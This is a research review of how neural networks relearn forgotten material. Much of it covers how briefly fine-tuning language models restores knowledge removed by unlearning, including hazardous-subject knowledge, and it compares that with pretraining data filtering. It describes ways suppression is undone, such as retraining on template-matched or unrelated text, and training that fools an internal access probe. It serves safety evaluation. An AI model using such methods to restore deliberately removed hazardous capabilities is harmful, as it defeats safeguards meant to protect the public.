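When Plantinga and colleagues retrained a model on German after it had learned German and then French, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a model that had learned only French (a saving of 0.143). To test whether any early language would have helped, they also retrained a model that had learned English before French. The German-first model needed 12.8% fewer steps than this English-first model. If the French-only model needed 1,000 steps, the English-first model would need about 983 and the German-first model 857. Nearly all of the saving therefore came from having learned German in particular.

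They located the trace in three ways, all of which pointed to the first four of the model's 12 encoder layers, which process sound before the model identifies speech sounds:

- **Reading out speech sounds:** A simple classifier identified German speech sounds more accurately from the German-first model than from the French-only one. The advantage was largest in layers 1 to 4, smaller in layers 5 to 8 and absent in layers 9 to 12.
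- **Comparing representations:** In layers 1 to 4, the German-first model still organised German recordings somewhat as a German-only model does. This similarity stopped fading after about 15,000 updates on French. The English-first model showed nearly as much of it, so part of the trace belongs to Germanic languages in general.
- **Replacing layers:** They exchanged groups of layers between the German-first and French-only models, briefly adapted the joins using French and then retrained both on German. The gap in relearning speed was smallest after they exchanged layers 1 to 4.

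The last test is the strongest evidence that these layers caused the savings, since a detectable trace might have no effect on learning. It is less clear how much of the savings depends on them, because the paper's abstract says the advantage disappears after the exchange, while its introduction says a significant fraction of it is lost.

More early training did not always leave a stronger trace. In three of the four language pairs, the trace in layers 1 to 4 was strongest when the switch came after about 5,000 to 6,700 updates and slightly weaker when it came after 8,400.

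Random drift should eventually erase a trace that nothing maintains, but this one levelled off. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that the later layers come to depend on the early ones, so changing the early layers would disrupt the later ones too. Training on French would then protect the features learned from German that French also uses, but it would leave much of German's vocabulary and grammar unprotected.

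The speech result may also be compatible with the rapid loss in the bilingual text model. After 1,000 steps of English, that model relearned French at nearly the speed of a model never exposed to French, and a difference that small could still be a saving as small as 14%.

### Repeated forgetting and relearning

A network that has relearned something once may relearn it faster the next time. Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, taught an image-recognition network ten tasks, each a yes-or-no question such as whether a picture contains a red object. They added the tasks one at a time, each time training the network on a mixture of the new task and old ones until it got at least 95% right on each.

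The retraining an old task needed fell with every round, roughly as a power law, so each doubling of the number of rounds cut it by about the same proportion. By the last few rounds, the first task needed almost none. Davidson and Mozer also copied the network before each round and trained the copies on the new task alone. The more often the network had practised an old task, the more slowly the copies forgot it.

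The one exception came when the second task was introduced. The network then needed more training to recover the first task than it had needed to learn it originally. This negative saving nearly vanished if the two tasks concerned different properties, such as colour and shape. Two-task experiments, the usual way to study forgetting, may therefore test networks under the conditions where they do worst.

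New tasks also became easier to learn, from the third onwards. Retraining therefore became easier through both general improvement at processing images and memory of particular tasks. The old tasks were also rehearsed together, so practice on one may have helped another.

Repetition helps much less when a network has little relevant knowledge to begin with. In *Retentive or Forgetful?*, Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023) taught language models 23 kinds of facts, one after another, and repeated the cycle many times. Randomly initialised models forgot each kind almost as soon as training on the next began, even after many cycles. Pretrained models also forgot at first, but they retained more with every cycle, and longer pretraining improved their retention.

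Repeatedly relearning a skill can make it last longer in some runs but not in others, even with the same network design. *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a program that repeatedly learned to cross a simple maze, then trained in an empty room until it could no longer cross the maze. Forgetting took longer each time in six runs, while in others the program forgot and relearned at a regular pace.

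The spacing of repetitions also matters. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, benchmark questions had the strongest effect on the finished model when they were spread most evenly through training. Questions concentrated near the end had less effect, even though the model had seen them more recently.

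## Language models regain deliberately suppressed knowledge after brief fine-tuning

The networks described so far forgot old material as a side effect of training on something else, but developers also make models forget on purpose. They may want to remove private data, copyrighted books or knowledge that could help someone carry out an attack. Training a new model without that material usually costs too much, so they alter the finished model instead, which is called unlearning. In most tests of current methods, brief fine-tuning brings back much of the suppressed knowledge, often even when the fine-tuning data doesn't contain the answers.

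### How unlearning methods work

Most methods use two collections of text. The forget set contains the material to suppress, and the retain set contains other material on which the model's performance should not drop.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set by adjusting the weights to raise the loss, which makes the correct next tokens less probable. The loss has no upper limit, so the process can continue until the model breaks down. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that answered a question about a novelist by repeating the word "keen".

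Preference-style penalties weaken as the suppression takes effect. According to Klochkov (2025), in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, the most common one scales each gradient-ascent update in proportion to

p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

where p is the probability the model now gives the text, p₀ is the probability it gave before unlearning, and β is a setting. If β is 1, this factor starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/10 once the text is a ninth as probable as before.

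Other methods disrupt representations by training some of the model's layers so that prompts on the unwanted subject produce activity resembling random noise, while activity on other prompts stays the same.

Unlearning may leave much of a model's processing unchanged. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's activity on the same inputs before and after unlearning. The activity hardly changed in the first two thirds of the layers, and the differences appeared in the later layers, closer to the output. This suggests that unlearning blocks access to the facts rather than erasing them, but similar activity does not prove that the model can still recover them, which retraining tests more directly.

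### Retraining on some facts and testing others

If a model quickly relearns facts from the forget set, it may have kept them or learned them again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this ambiguity by retraining models on some of the suppressed facts and testing them on the rest. Earlier researchers had tested unrehearsed items for free-lunch learning in much the same way.

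The researchers count a fact as removed only if the weights carry no information about the answer. For example, a model that had lost the founding date of the World Health Organization would have the same weights, apart from chance variation, if the organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. To check for removal, they retrain the model on some facts and test it on others, which must be independent so that nobody could work out the tested facts from the retrained ones. Any tested fact that returns must then have been in the weights already.

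Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Three of their forget sets covered knowledge from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, academic exam questions, and questions on hazardous subjects. They divided each set into five parts, made the model unlearn all five, retrained it on four, and tested it on the fifth. For the unlearning, they tried training on wrong answers, disrupting the model's representations, and gradient ascent balanced by training on a retain set.

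Their measure is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. This rate somewhat overstates recovery, because guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one scored 53% after retraining, the recovery rate would be 88%, but only 80% of the accuracy above chance would have been recovered. Even so, most of the knowledge was evidently still there. When Deeb and Roger suppressed the event years so strongly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, retraining still recovered most of them.

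The result was different for a fourth forget set, invented people's birth years that the model had learned in fine-tuning. After two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, so accuracy must also have been below 35%. A model that had never seen the birth years reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so retraining revealed little remaining knowledge after these two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. Experiments with invented facts, which many other studies use, may therefore overstate how thoroughly unlearning removes knowledge from pretraining.

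Retraining might also miss facts that a model has suppressed one by one. To test this, Deeb and Roger taught a model birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then changed only the second half to suppress some birth years while preserving others. Accuracy on the suppressed birth years fell from 98% to 35%. Retraining on some of these raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. They warn that the test could miss facts that are each hidden in a separate place, so low recovery does not prove that the knowledge was removed.

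### Related text and similar sentences

Fine-tuning on text from outside the forget set can also restore suppressed knowledge. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) suppressed a model's answers to questions on hazardous subjects, then fine-tuned it on general public information that did not contain those answers. Another language model graded the replies from 1 to 10. In one case, unlearning by gradient ascent lowered the average grade from 5.92 to 1.67, and fine-tuning raised it to 5.2. Part of that rise may reflect better writing, because the model produced garbled text after unlearning.

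They also tested whether a model could recover specific names. They made a model forget everything in a collection of Harry Potter material, then retrained it on passages that never mentioned Hermione Granger. In this experiment and a similar one with invented authors, retraining brought back the missing names in more than 70% of tests when unlearning had been light. It worked less well after stronger unlearning.

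Hu and colleagues attribute this to associations that unlearning leaves in place. They had a model memorise lists of first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. Next, they retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had appeared seven times in each list, the model produced "Mark" after "Anthony" in 8% of tests after 7 retraining steps and in all tests after 17. When the pair had appeared only once, the model never recovered it.

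They concluded that retraining works better when its text is more closely related to the suppressed material. But related text is often similar in form as well as subject. The passages without Hermione came from the same collection as the tested material, so they shared its form and subject.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, separated the two. They re-examined a benchmark from Hu's group in which text on the same topic had restored the most knowledge. The benchmark used a fixed number of training passes through each collection of text, so models trained on larger collections received more updates. When Yoon and colleagues used the same number of updates for every collection and compared the best result from each, most of the advantage of same-topic text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even meaningless filler text worked about as well as text on the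 topic.

A controlled comparison used a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of those authors. The test asked for an author's full name, given details such as a birthplace and birth date. One retraining set asked other questions about the same ten authors and included their names, as in "In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born?" The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the test. After unlearning by 50 updates of gradient ascent, retraining on the same authors restored none of the missing names, while retraining on the same kind of question restored them within a few updates.

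Yoon and colleagues trace this to the repetitive wording of the forget set. Each answer contains a template, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. Unlearning raised the loss more on the template than on the name. Retraining on other authors restored the template, and the model then produced the forgotten names again.

Questions with the same wording also ask for the same kind of fact, so the comparison alone cannot show that wording is the cause. A further experiment by Yoon and colleagues supports that explanation. They paraphrased the forget set in many ways before unlearning, which kept the task the same but varied the template. After 50 unlearning updates, retraining on the other authors' names no longer restored the missing ones.

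Two earlier results also fit this explanation. Deeb and Roger's exam subjects had little in common except their multiple-choice format, yet retraining on some subjects restored knowledge of others. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with first names, retraining on lists of female names brought back "Mark" in 20% of tests. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so in 9%, no more often than gibberish did.

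Hu and colleagues' experiments therefore show that text without the answers can restore them, but not that a shared topic causes the recovery. Yoon and colleagues' design tests that question better, and their results suggest that form matters more than topic, at least for invented facts in rigid sentences. The evidence from more natural text is weaker. On a scale from 0 to 1, their measure of similarity to the tested Harry Potter material was 0.189 for text on the topic and 0.182 for the filler. This small difference is consistent with the two texts' equal effects but does not show that form caused the recovery.

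Klochkov found that a model regained suppressed knowledge after fine-tuning on data that seemed unrelated to that knowledge. The model had memorised a set of BBC news articles and then unlearned some of them. He fine-tuned it on a general collection of instructions and answers, which was unlikely to include the articles. The table shows the model's scores, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Test | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After general fine-tuning |
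|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions about the suppressed articles | 64.2 | 40.2 | 58.1 |
| Word-for-word completion of those articles | 56.3 | 12.3 | 14.3 |
| Questions about the retained articles | 55.2 | 51.6 | 53.8 |
| General knowledge | 40.0 | 33.2 | 40.8 |

A model that had never seen the suppressed articles scored 33.1 on the questions about them. The fine-tuned model regained about three quarters of what it had lost on those questions but hardly any of the exact wording. Klochkov concluded that the knowledge had stayed in the weights. Unlearning had also damaged the model's general ability to answer questions, and repairing that ability probably made the news facts accessible again. Better question answering alone is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since the score on retained articles rose by only 2.2 points. However, Klochkov did not fine-tune the never-exposed model in the same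 way, so he could not measure how much general practice contributed to the gain.

Earlier training can also speed up relearning when its effects barely show in the model's answers. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain this for behaviours such as safe replies. Suppose two models each give a safe reply only 1% of the time. The first model's safe replies are spread evenly over ten phrasings, including the one in the safety training data, while 90% of the second model's safe replies use that phrasing. In the simplest version of their theory, the part of the update that comes from the training examples depends on the share of safe replies that already use that phrasing. If unsafe replies never use it, that part is nine times as large for the second model. Huang and colleagues found faster relearning of this kind for safe behaviour and for the tone of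 a text.

### Rebuilding a concept and destroying a model

Fast recovery does not always mean that the old knowledge survived. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) disabled the half of a small language model's units that responded most distinctively to place names. The model's task was to pick out names of people, places and organisations. Its F1 score, which combines how many of the names the model finds with how often its picks are right, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two epochs of retraining on the original task raised the score to 0.915.

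Units that responded to place names were originally most common in the last layer, but after retraining they were most common in a middle layer. Many of the units that began responding to place names had already responded to similar words, which may have made the concept easier to relearn.

But the retraining data contained place names with the correct labels, so the model could have learned the concept again from what remained of its general knowledge. The original fine-tuning took three epochs to reach 0.937, while the damaged model reached only 0.928 after eight. By that measure there were no savings, although losing half its units may have made the model slower to learn anything.

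A control experiment in a different small model raises another doubt. Disabling random units lowered the F1 score from 0.443 to 0.219, while disabling the supposed place-name units lowered it only from 0.434 to 0.385. The model recovered more slowly from the random damage, but it also had more to recover. The study shows that a network can work around missing units, but is weak evidence that the concept survived.

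Other damage is too severe to repair. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify forgetting by whether retraining reverses it and whether it also ruins abilities the model was meant to keep. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent at three learning rates to make a model unlearn 100 batches of scientific abstracts and computer code, one after another, and then retrained it on the forgotten material. Before unlearning, the model scored 78.9% on that material. Drift in the table is the average distance that the activity in each layer had moved from the original model's, along that layer's two main directions of variation.

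| Unlearning rate, relative to the lowest | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining | Drift after unlearning | Drift after retraining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.05% | 2.1% | 133 | 105 |

Accuracy collapsed at all three rates and recovered at all but the highest. The drift was already different in that case before retraining began. Xu and colleagues explain that a small change near the output can ruin a model's answers while leaving the earlier layers intact, whereas large changes in many layers compound one another. At the highest rate, accuracy on retained material also fell from 65.5% to zero and recovered only to 1.8%, so the abstracts and code were not removed selectively.

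The retraining in these runs used the forgotten material itself, and at the two lower rates the model ended up slightly better on it than before unlearning. Some of the recovery was therefore probably new learning. This makes the runs a weaker measure of what unlearning left behind than Deeb and Roger's test on independent facts.

Xu and colleagues found one case that came closer to lasting, selective forgetting. They combined gradient ascent with training on retained material and changed only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forgotten material fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. But accuracy on retained material also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%. They call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible" only for retraining on unrelated data. Retraining on the forgotten material might have restored more, since even a tenth of it was enough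 to restore performance in their main experiments.

### Forecasting recovery

Xu and colleagues could recognise the ruined model from its internal activity, but predicting differences among models that still work is harder. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 398 publicly released models that had unlearned facts about invented authors through one of eight methods.

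They test for answers that a model represents internally but does not give. They ask the model about an author without naming the author, and keep only the questions that the model does not answer with the name. They then use an approximation of the later layers to convert activity in the middle of the network into a ranking of possible next tokens. If part of the name is among the top ten, they count the fact as accessible.

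Song and colleagues scale the result between two reference models:

access score = (A − A_never) / (A_original − A_never)

where A is the share of facts accessible in the unlearned model, A_never is the share in a model that never saw the authors, and A_original is the share before unlearning. If these shares were 45%, 10% and 60%, the score would be 35/50 = 0.70. The median over all the models was 0.69, and 85% of the models had more accessible facts than the never-exposed one.

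To test whether the score predicts relearning, they fine-tuned a selection of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. They gave the never-exposed model the same training so they could subtract what any model would gain from it. Models with higher scores tended to recover sooner. The rank correlation between the score and the number of steps needed was −0.70, where −1 would mean that a higher score always went with faster recovery. The correlation with the share of facts recovered was weaker, at 0.35, and only 0.18 among models that passed the usual test of forgetting.

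The score could not predict which facts would return. Given one fact that came back and one that did not, it ranked the one that came back higher 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route that many facts share, and that retraining reopens it for all of them. This resembles the common shift that Palit and colleagues found after training on new biographies.

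Song and colleagues also trained models to lower the score during unlearning. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. The training had evidently made the names harder for the test to detect without removing the knowledge behind them. By contrast, some models that had not been trained to lower the score recovered almost nothing. In one of these, the usual signs of stored facts were nearly absent, and none of the tested facts returned.

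### Methods that resist relearning

In 2026 several groups designed unlearning methods to withstand retraining. These methods are hard to judge, mainly because a model may recover slowly without having lost the knowledge. It may have started from a lower score or become slower to learn anything.

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) introduces LOCUS, a method that changes only the parts of a model that causal tests connect with the unwanted ability. The study compares LOCUS with other methods by starting each model at about 40% accuracy on a hazardous-knowledge test, then briefly retraining it on that subject. Accuracy generally recovered more slowly with LOCUS at the later checkpoints, but it still rose substantially, and the study describes recovery as delayed rather than prevented.

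*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) applies a stricter test to a simpler kind of model, which stores a network of facts as lists of numbers. The retraining data contain none of the forgotten facts, and a model never trained on those facts receives the same retraining for comparison.

Yoon and colleagues' paraphrasing method also preserved more of the model's other knowledge. The average score on retained authors was 0.31 after unlearning with paraphrases and 0.16 without them. The researchers tested the method's resistance to relearning mainly with text that resembled the original questions, so other kinds of retraining might still restore the names.

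*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) shows that low accuracy before retraining is a poor guide to whether a model has lost the suppressed knowledge. When every method was followed by the same amount of retraining, the methods that had seemed to cause the most forgetting were often the ones that showed the most recovery. On one model, two methods had lowered accuracy on the suppressed subject almost to chance, and retraining raised it by 27 and 28 percentage points. Some other models recovered almost nothing, but only because unlearning had ruined them.

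Recovery also depends on the kind of question. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests ways of recovering facts without adding new knowledge. For five of the unlearning methods, recovery in most of the models tested was higher on questions that combine several facts than on direct questions. A method can therefore suppress the direct answer to a question but leave the same information accessible in other ways.

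A model that resists one retraining procedure may not resist another. Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had been trained with a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After trying a wider range of training settings, they reached accuracy as high as they got by retraining the original model. A model that recovers slowly under one set of conditions may therefore still have the knowledge but resist that kind of training.

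### Suppressing knowledge and leaving it out

Unlearning trains a model directly against unwanted knowledge, while training on filtered text only omits that knowledge. Omission can still make old answers less probable, as it did for the deleted grammar rules in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, but it may not do so for every part of the omitted subject.

The gradient-ascent run that suppressed the invented authors' names took 50 updates, while continued pretraining can involve many thousands, which leaves far more time for knowledge to erode.

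Strong unlearning by gradient ascent can also destroy a model's general abilities, whereas training on filtered text still exercises most of them. Filtered text still contains the sentence patterns in which the missing facts appeared, so a model trained on it is less likely to have suppressed those patterns. Retraining on a few similarly worded examples may therefore restore much less than it does after unlearning.

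## Comparison with models that never learned the material

A steep recovery curve may mean that the model retained some knowledge or that it learns quickly in general. Only the model's advantage over one that never learned the material, when both get the same retraining, counts as memory.

### One fact, three histories

Zhou made this comparison for individual facts in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each of the 576 invented facts linked a made-up name to one of eight possible answers, as in "Myrorak's element is zoridium". Zhou first dropped the 12.6% of candidate facts whose answer the model already ranked first.

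Copies of the model were then trained on text that treated a fact in one of three ways. In the learned history, the text included the fact. In the control history, it mentioned Myrorak in another context and gave zoridium as the element of something else, so the model was trained on the same words but never on the fact. In the wrong-answer history, the text gave Myrorak's element as queltrium. Zhou rotated the facts among the copies so that each fact was used in all three histories and no history had easier facts than another.

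Zhou then trained all the copies on the same 3,000 or so new facts, without repeating the old ones. After 100 steps, Zhou retrained the copies on the correct facts, one fact at a time, and tested them with prompts worded differently from the training text. The main results come from 192 facts that Zhou had not used to make any design decisions.

The measure starts from p, the probability the model gives the right answer when choosing among the eight, and converts it to log odds:

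L = ln(p / (1 − p))

The unit is the nat, and one more nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The gain after u updates of retraining is L(u) − L(0). Zhou averaged the gains after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates and defined the savings as

S = average gain for learned facts − average gain for control facts

Suppose retraining raises a learned fact's score from −1.0 to an average of 2.2 over those updates, a gain of 3.2. The same fact's score in the control history rises from −1.4 to 1.6, a gain of 3.0, so S is 0.2. S does not include the learned fact's 0.4 head start, because each gain is measured from its own starting point.

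In three runs with different random seeds, S was 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162, averaging 0.177 nats. Having once learned a fact therefore multiplied the odds of the right answer by an extra factor of 1.19 during early retraining. The effect was small, but the 95% interval excluded zero in every run. These runs used only the learned and control histories. When Zhou repeated the experiment with all three histories, the mean was 0.170, although the interval in one run included zero.

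The wrong-answer history tests whether practising a question, even with the wrong answer, could explain the savings. A model that has learned a wrong answer to "What is Myrorak's element?" might learn the correct one faster simply because it has practised the question. If so, the wrong-answer facts should have gained more than the control facts, but they gained 0.002 nats less, a negligible difference. This makes practice an unlikely explanation but does not quite exclude it, because the wrong answer may have interfered with learning the right one and cancelled a small benefit.

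To express the savings as training effort, Zhou taught the model another 192 facts that it had never seen in any form. Such a fact typically took 3.7 to 4.0 updates to reach a probability of 90%. The learned facts reached that level 0.69 updates sooner than the control facts, a saving of about 18% of the updates needed to teach a new fact. The figure is rough, because Zhou tested the model only after two and four updates and had to estimate when the probability reached 90% in between.

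The learned facts returned almost at once, but mostly because the model could learn even a completely new fact in about four updates.

The experiment's main limitation is that the model had only partly forgotten the facts. When retraining began, the learned facts were still 0.38 to 0.43 nats ahead of the control facts, a larger difference than the savings. If facts that start higher also gain faster, some of S could come from this head start. Zhou estimated what S would be for facts with no head start, and the estimate was positive in every run, but it partly relies on extending a trend beyond the data.

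Zhou also tried to make the model forget completely by training it on wrong answers at a higher learning rate. This cut the head start to 0.09 nats but ruined the model, leaving it about as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 1,900 equally likely ones. S is also misleading when the model has forgotten too little. Before any training on new facts, S was −4.89, because the model already knew the original facts and had almost no room to improve on them. Between 50 and 250 steps of that training, S stayed close to 0.2. The experiment covers one small model and a few hundred steps of other training, so it doesn't show how long such savings last.

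### Identical answers, different relearning

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, avoided the problem of partial forgetting by making a model that had learned the material behave like one that never had. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two models' predictions were almost the same.

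When they retrained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster at every learning rate they tried. This difference had not been visible in the predictions. To check whether imitation itself had made the model a faster learner, they trained a randomly initialised network to imitate the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The advantage must therefore have come from something that remained in the formerly bilingual model's weights but no longer showed in its outputs.

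The bilingual model had also trained on twice as much text, which might have made it a better learner in general. A second experiment, with arithmetic, avoids this problem by training both models for 1,000 steps. One model learned all four operations, while the other learned only addition and subtraction and read extra English text instead of multiplication and division problems. Again, the model that had once learned multiplication and division relearned them much faster after imitation, and the randomly initialised imitator did not have this advantage.

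This is stronger evidence of hidden memory than Zhou's result, because almost no difference in behaviour remained that could explain the faster relearning. But the imitation worked directly on Korean text, which makes it a form of unlearning, so the result is weak evidence about forgetting through disuse.

Lee and colleagues then turned the result into a way of removing knowledge. They suppressed Korean in a model with ordinary unlearning methods and trained a fresh network to imitate the suppressed model. The fresh network kept the wanted abilities and relearned Korean far more slowly than the suppressed model did. To save computation, they also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights instead of starting from scratch:

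new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random noise

α sets how much of the old network to replace, and β sets the strength of the noise. Imitation training then repairs the damaged network. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered text, while using 60% to 80% as much computation. The slower relearning after heavier damage fits the idea that the savings were stored in the weights.

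### Learning a withheld skill for the first time

A never-exposed model can also learn very quickly. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how quickly, starting with models that predict the next move in records of chess games. In about 7% of positions, the player to move is in check and has to get the king out of danger. Marosi and Antal left the replies to check in the text but removed them from the loss, so the model could read these moves but was never trained to predict them.

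They later restored the replies to the loss and counted the tokens the model needed before it gave legal moves a total probability of 60% when in check. From the most advanced checkpoint of each run, this took 0.10% to 0.78% of the tokens that a randomly initialised model of the same size needed. Including the 50 preparatory steps before the replies were restored raises the figure to between 3.1% and 7.5%. By the savings formula, this is a saving of more than 90% on a skill the models had never been trained to perform.

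Models trained without the replies to check still learned most of what they needed from the rest of the games. One such model put about half of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king were not in check. Among the legal replies, however, its top-ranked move matched the player's in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. When the replies were added back to the training data, the first million tokens shifted about a third of the probability away from moves that ignored the check, mostly towards king moves. The model's ranking of the legal replies did not change, because it was already good and the model only had to learn which moves to exclude.

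Models trained only on games without checks predicted replies to check almost as well as fully trained models. At the first check of a new game, they ranked the actual reply first among the legal ones in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for fully trained models. Their training games contained no replies to check, so their accuracy can't have come from reading such replies without being trained on them.

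Marosi and Antal took a model whose training data had included no checks and trained it on 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, which no piece can block. The probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% in new positions of that kind, but fell slightly, from 39% to 35%, in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. By contrast, in Deeb and Roger's experiments, retraining on some suppressed facts brought back others. Wide recovery of items left out of retraining is therefore better evidence of memory than fast recovery of the retrained items.

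Marosi and Antal tested whether a well-trained chess model simply learns any new rule quickly. They scrambled the names of the moves in every reply to check, always in the same way. For a randomly initialised model, the scrambled rule was as easy to learn as the real one, to within 6%. The trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule as for the real one, so much of their advantage was specific to the real skill.

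Savings that are specific to one subject look like memory of that subject, but here related material produced them without any such memory. This is a problem for any relearning experiment that uses real subjects, though Zhou's invented facts avoid it.

### Why the cost falls as a model improves

The never-exposed model also has to be at the right stage of training. Marosi and Antal measured a model's general progress by its background loss, which is its prediction error on held-out data outside the withheld material. They then looked up how well a fully trained model of the same size performed the skill at that background loss. The surplus is how far that model exceeded their target level, in log odds.

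If the surplus is zero, a chess model without the skill needed about 30% of the tokens that a randomly initialised one did. The relation beyond that point is

cost ≈ 0.30 × 10^(−1.12 × surplus)

A chess model with a surplus of 1 needs about 2.3% of the tokens, and one with a surplus of 2 needs about 0.17%. Each unit of surplus divided the number of tokens needed by roughly 13 in chess, by 8 for a grammatical skill in web text, and by 4 for a skill in a written notation for molecules. So if researchers compare a model that has forgotten the material with a less advanced one that was never exposed to it, the second model will learn slowly for reasons unrelated to memory, and they will overestimate the savings.

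A model's current score on the withheld skill barely predicts how much training it will need to learn that skill. Among models that all scored near the bottom of the scale, ranking by the surplus put 85% of pairs in the right order of training needed. Ranking by the score put 53% in the right order, which is close to chance. Two models with similarly low scores on a subject may need very different amounts of training to learn it.

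The same pattern held in models with seven billion parameters. In two runs, Marosi and Antal removed the names of countries' capitals from the loss and restored them at six points in training. From the first three points, neither model reached the target before the retraining ended. From the last three, in order, one model needed 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the tokens that training from scratch took, and the other needed 22%, 12% and 1.1%. When they assigned the capitals to the wrong countries, the final checkpoint needed 12 times as many tokens as for the true ones, while a randomly initialised model needed 1.3 times as many. Ordinary text about France often mentions Paris, which probably explains much of the difference.

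### The model that regained Rust

Marosi and Antal tested a whole subject, the programming language Rust. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 3.9 billion tokens of text from which they had removed 97% of the Rust. At points in Rust code where a correct prediction required knowing the language, the model was right 52% of the time, compared with 76% for a model trained on unfiltered text.

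They then continued training the filtered model on the unfiltered text. It closed half of the gap after 9.4 million tokens. The unfiltered model had needed 450 million tokens from the start of training to reach the same accuracy, so the filtered one took 2.1% as many. Its ability to write working code recovered too, though more slowly. Before the continued training, 18% of its attempts at 212 short programming tasks compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After another 500 million tokens, the figures were 37% and 41%.

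Only about 0.22% of the unfiltered text was Rust, so the 9.4 million tokens that closed half the gap contained about 21,000 tokens of it. The model had already read 259,000 tokens of Rust that the filter had missed. With those included, it had read 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model had at the same accuracy, so the saving is much smaller than it appears from the 2.1% figure.

The missed Rust does not fully explain the fast learning, because smaller models also quickly learned subjects that researchers had completely removed from their training data. Marosi and Antal trained 12 models of 20 to 300 million parameters without any documents on astronomy, in Rust or in Chinese. Eleven of them closed half the gap with 1.9% to 7.5% of the text on the subject that they would have needed from scratch. Some of the savings evidently come from general knowledge of code or written language.

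### How much retraining filtered models need

Other researchers have filtered a subject out of a model's training data and then tried to teach it to the model, with results that seem to conflict. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, filtering out documents related to a hazardous area of biology. Their stricter filter discarded 8% to 9% of all documents. They then retrained the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text on the subject, over about 10,000 steps. The models were still resistant to this retraining, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

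The researchers also retrained the models on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biology. Models with suppressed knowledge soon began to answer the test questions again, but the filtered models' scores did not change, as one would expect if they had no hidden knowledge for the retraining to recover. The filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it, so they had kept the ability to reason about the subject.

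In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from the training text of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared three methods: dropping whole documents, leaving medical tokens in the text but excluding them from the loss, and replacing each medical token with a blank marker. With the last method, their largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Yet when they retrained filtered models on medical articles, these caught up with unfiltered ones after less than 0.2% of the pretraining tokens, according to Marosi and Antal.

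Protein models, which learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences much as language models predict missing words, gave a similar result. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained such models on 315 billion tokens without viral proteins and then retrained them on the missing sequences. The largest, with three billion parameters, caught up with its counterpart trained on unfiltered data after 0.79 to 1.31 billion tokens of retraining, which cost less than $80. The retraining made all the models they checked slightly worse at predicting other proteins.

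The table expresses each amount of retraining as a share of the tokens in pretraining.

| Study and withheld material | Pretraining tokens | Retraining tokens | Share | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, hazardous biology | 550 billion | 305 million | 0.055% | Still resisted |
| Rathi and Radford, medicine | Varied with model size | Varied with model size | Under 0.2% | Caught up |
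| Marosi and Antal, Rust | 3.9 billion | 9.4 million | 0.24% | Closed half the gap |
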